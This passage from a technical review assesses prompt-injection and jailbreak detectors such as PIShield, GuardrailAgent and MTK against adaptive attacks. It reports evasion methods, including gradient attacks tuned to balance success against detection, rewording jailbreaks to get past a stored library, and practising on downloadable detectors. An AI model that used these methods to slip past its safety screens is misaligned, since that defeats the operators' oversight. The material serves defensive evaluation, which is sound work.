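where h is the classifier's probability that the text is contaminated, and L is low when the agent's model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The developers suggest that the two goals conflict, because text that steers the model also becomes easier to detect. The LLMail-Inject contest supports this to some extent, since emails that detectors flagged were also more likely to work on the model.

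This attacker knew more than the one in Nasr and colleagues' tests but made less effort. The developers ran GCG, a gradient attack, for 100 steps instead of the usual 500, with λ fixed at 1. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that rewrite the text directly, which the PIShield test didn't include. The results also give only the share of attacks that PIShield missed, not how many would have worked on the agent's model.

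Chang and colleagues ran two adaptive tests on GuardrailAgent's input check. In one, they added standard injections to jailbreaks to try to make the check give an uncertain answer, but found no reliable way to do so. In the other, a language model reworded jailbreaks to make them less similar to the stored ones. More of them got past the library search, but the overall detection rate, already high, improved, possibly because rewording made the attack strategy easier to recognise.

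The rewording targeted only the library, so the other detector received text that nobody had designed to evade it, as in prompt-shield's adaptive tests. GuardrailAgent's results in ordinary tests also vary with the kind of attack. It caught every jailbreak from several fixed templates, but only 70% to 77% of those from PAIR, a program that revises each prompt using the target model's replies. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 benign prompts.

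GuardrailAgent can also adapt. When the input check misses a jailbreak but the reply check catches it, the system adds the prompt to its library. Starting with an empty library, it went from catching 3% of jailbreaks to 80% after about 90 attacks. But it can't add jailbreaks that both checks miss. Among jailbreaks that had produced unsafe replies, the input check missed 13.7%, and the reply check caught only 15.9% of those, so about five in six misses would not have been added to the library.

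### The MTK re-test

Zhang and colleagues, who developed MTK, ran white-box attacks on four other jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. Like PIShield's developers, they used GCG and gave the attacker two goals, but they tuned the balance between the goals for each detector. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of benign prompts.

| Detector | Ordinary GCG attacks caught, Llama 2 | Adaptive attacks caught, Llama 2 | Adaptive attacks caught, Vicuna |
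|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

HSF is the closest of these to PIShield, since it also applies a small classifier to hidden states. It did poorly even against ordinary attacks on Llama 2, and it caught no adaptive attacks on Vicuna. So reading a model's activations doesn't by itself protect a detector from an attacker who can read them too. These results don't show that PIShield would fail, because the attacks were jailbreaks and the models were different.

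An attack's success can depend on how it balances the two goals. In one version of the attack on MTK, raising the weight on evasion from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced the share of jailbreaks that worked on the model from 75% to zero. A test with a single fixed weight, like PIShield's, could easily miss the best setting for the attacker.

Similar caution applies to MTK's own results. Its detection rate fell to 29% in one setting, although only 21% of the jailbreaks in that setting worked on the model. MTK scores a prompt by the ranks of its neighbours, and ranks have no useful gradient, so the attackers had to optimise an approximation. A search attack needs only the detector's score, so it could target MTK directly.

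### Fewer attempts and less feedback

Real attackers often don't see a detector's score, but participants in the competition didn't need one. ProtectAI v2, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard are also free to download, so an attacker can practise on a copy and see every score, as with BAGEL's base model. A detector trained on private data is harder to copy, and a text that passes the public version may not pass the private one.

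Limiting the number of attempts helps only if the limit is strict. The table shows the chance of at least one success, assuming attempts are independent.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

In the competition, about 1% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Guard 2. If attempts were independent, at least one in 100 would more likely than not succeed at that rate. Real attempts aren't independent, because feedback can improve later ones and an attacker with no new ideas may keep failing. The search attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

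An operator can suspend a user's account after a few flagged requests, well before the 21 to 46 queries that the search typically needed against a detector. Planted text is harder to limit, because an attacker can send emails from many addresses or edit a web page repeatedly. But this attacker gets less feedback, and often can't tell whether the screen blocked the text or the agent ignored it.

Many attackers are unskilled, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can block some unsophisticated attacks. Their results for the stock attack suggest that this depends heavily on the detector. With the Gemini agent, PIGuard cut the attack's success rate from 30% to zero and ProtectAI v2 halved it, but Prompt Guard 2 reduced it only to 26% and Model Armor to 28%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the attack succeeded in 35% of scenarios with or without Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 had stopped 81% of attacks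 in Meta's own AgentDojo test. Differences in the attacks or the threshold may explain the gap. An operator who wants a screen mainly for unskilled attackers should test it on the agent it will protect.
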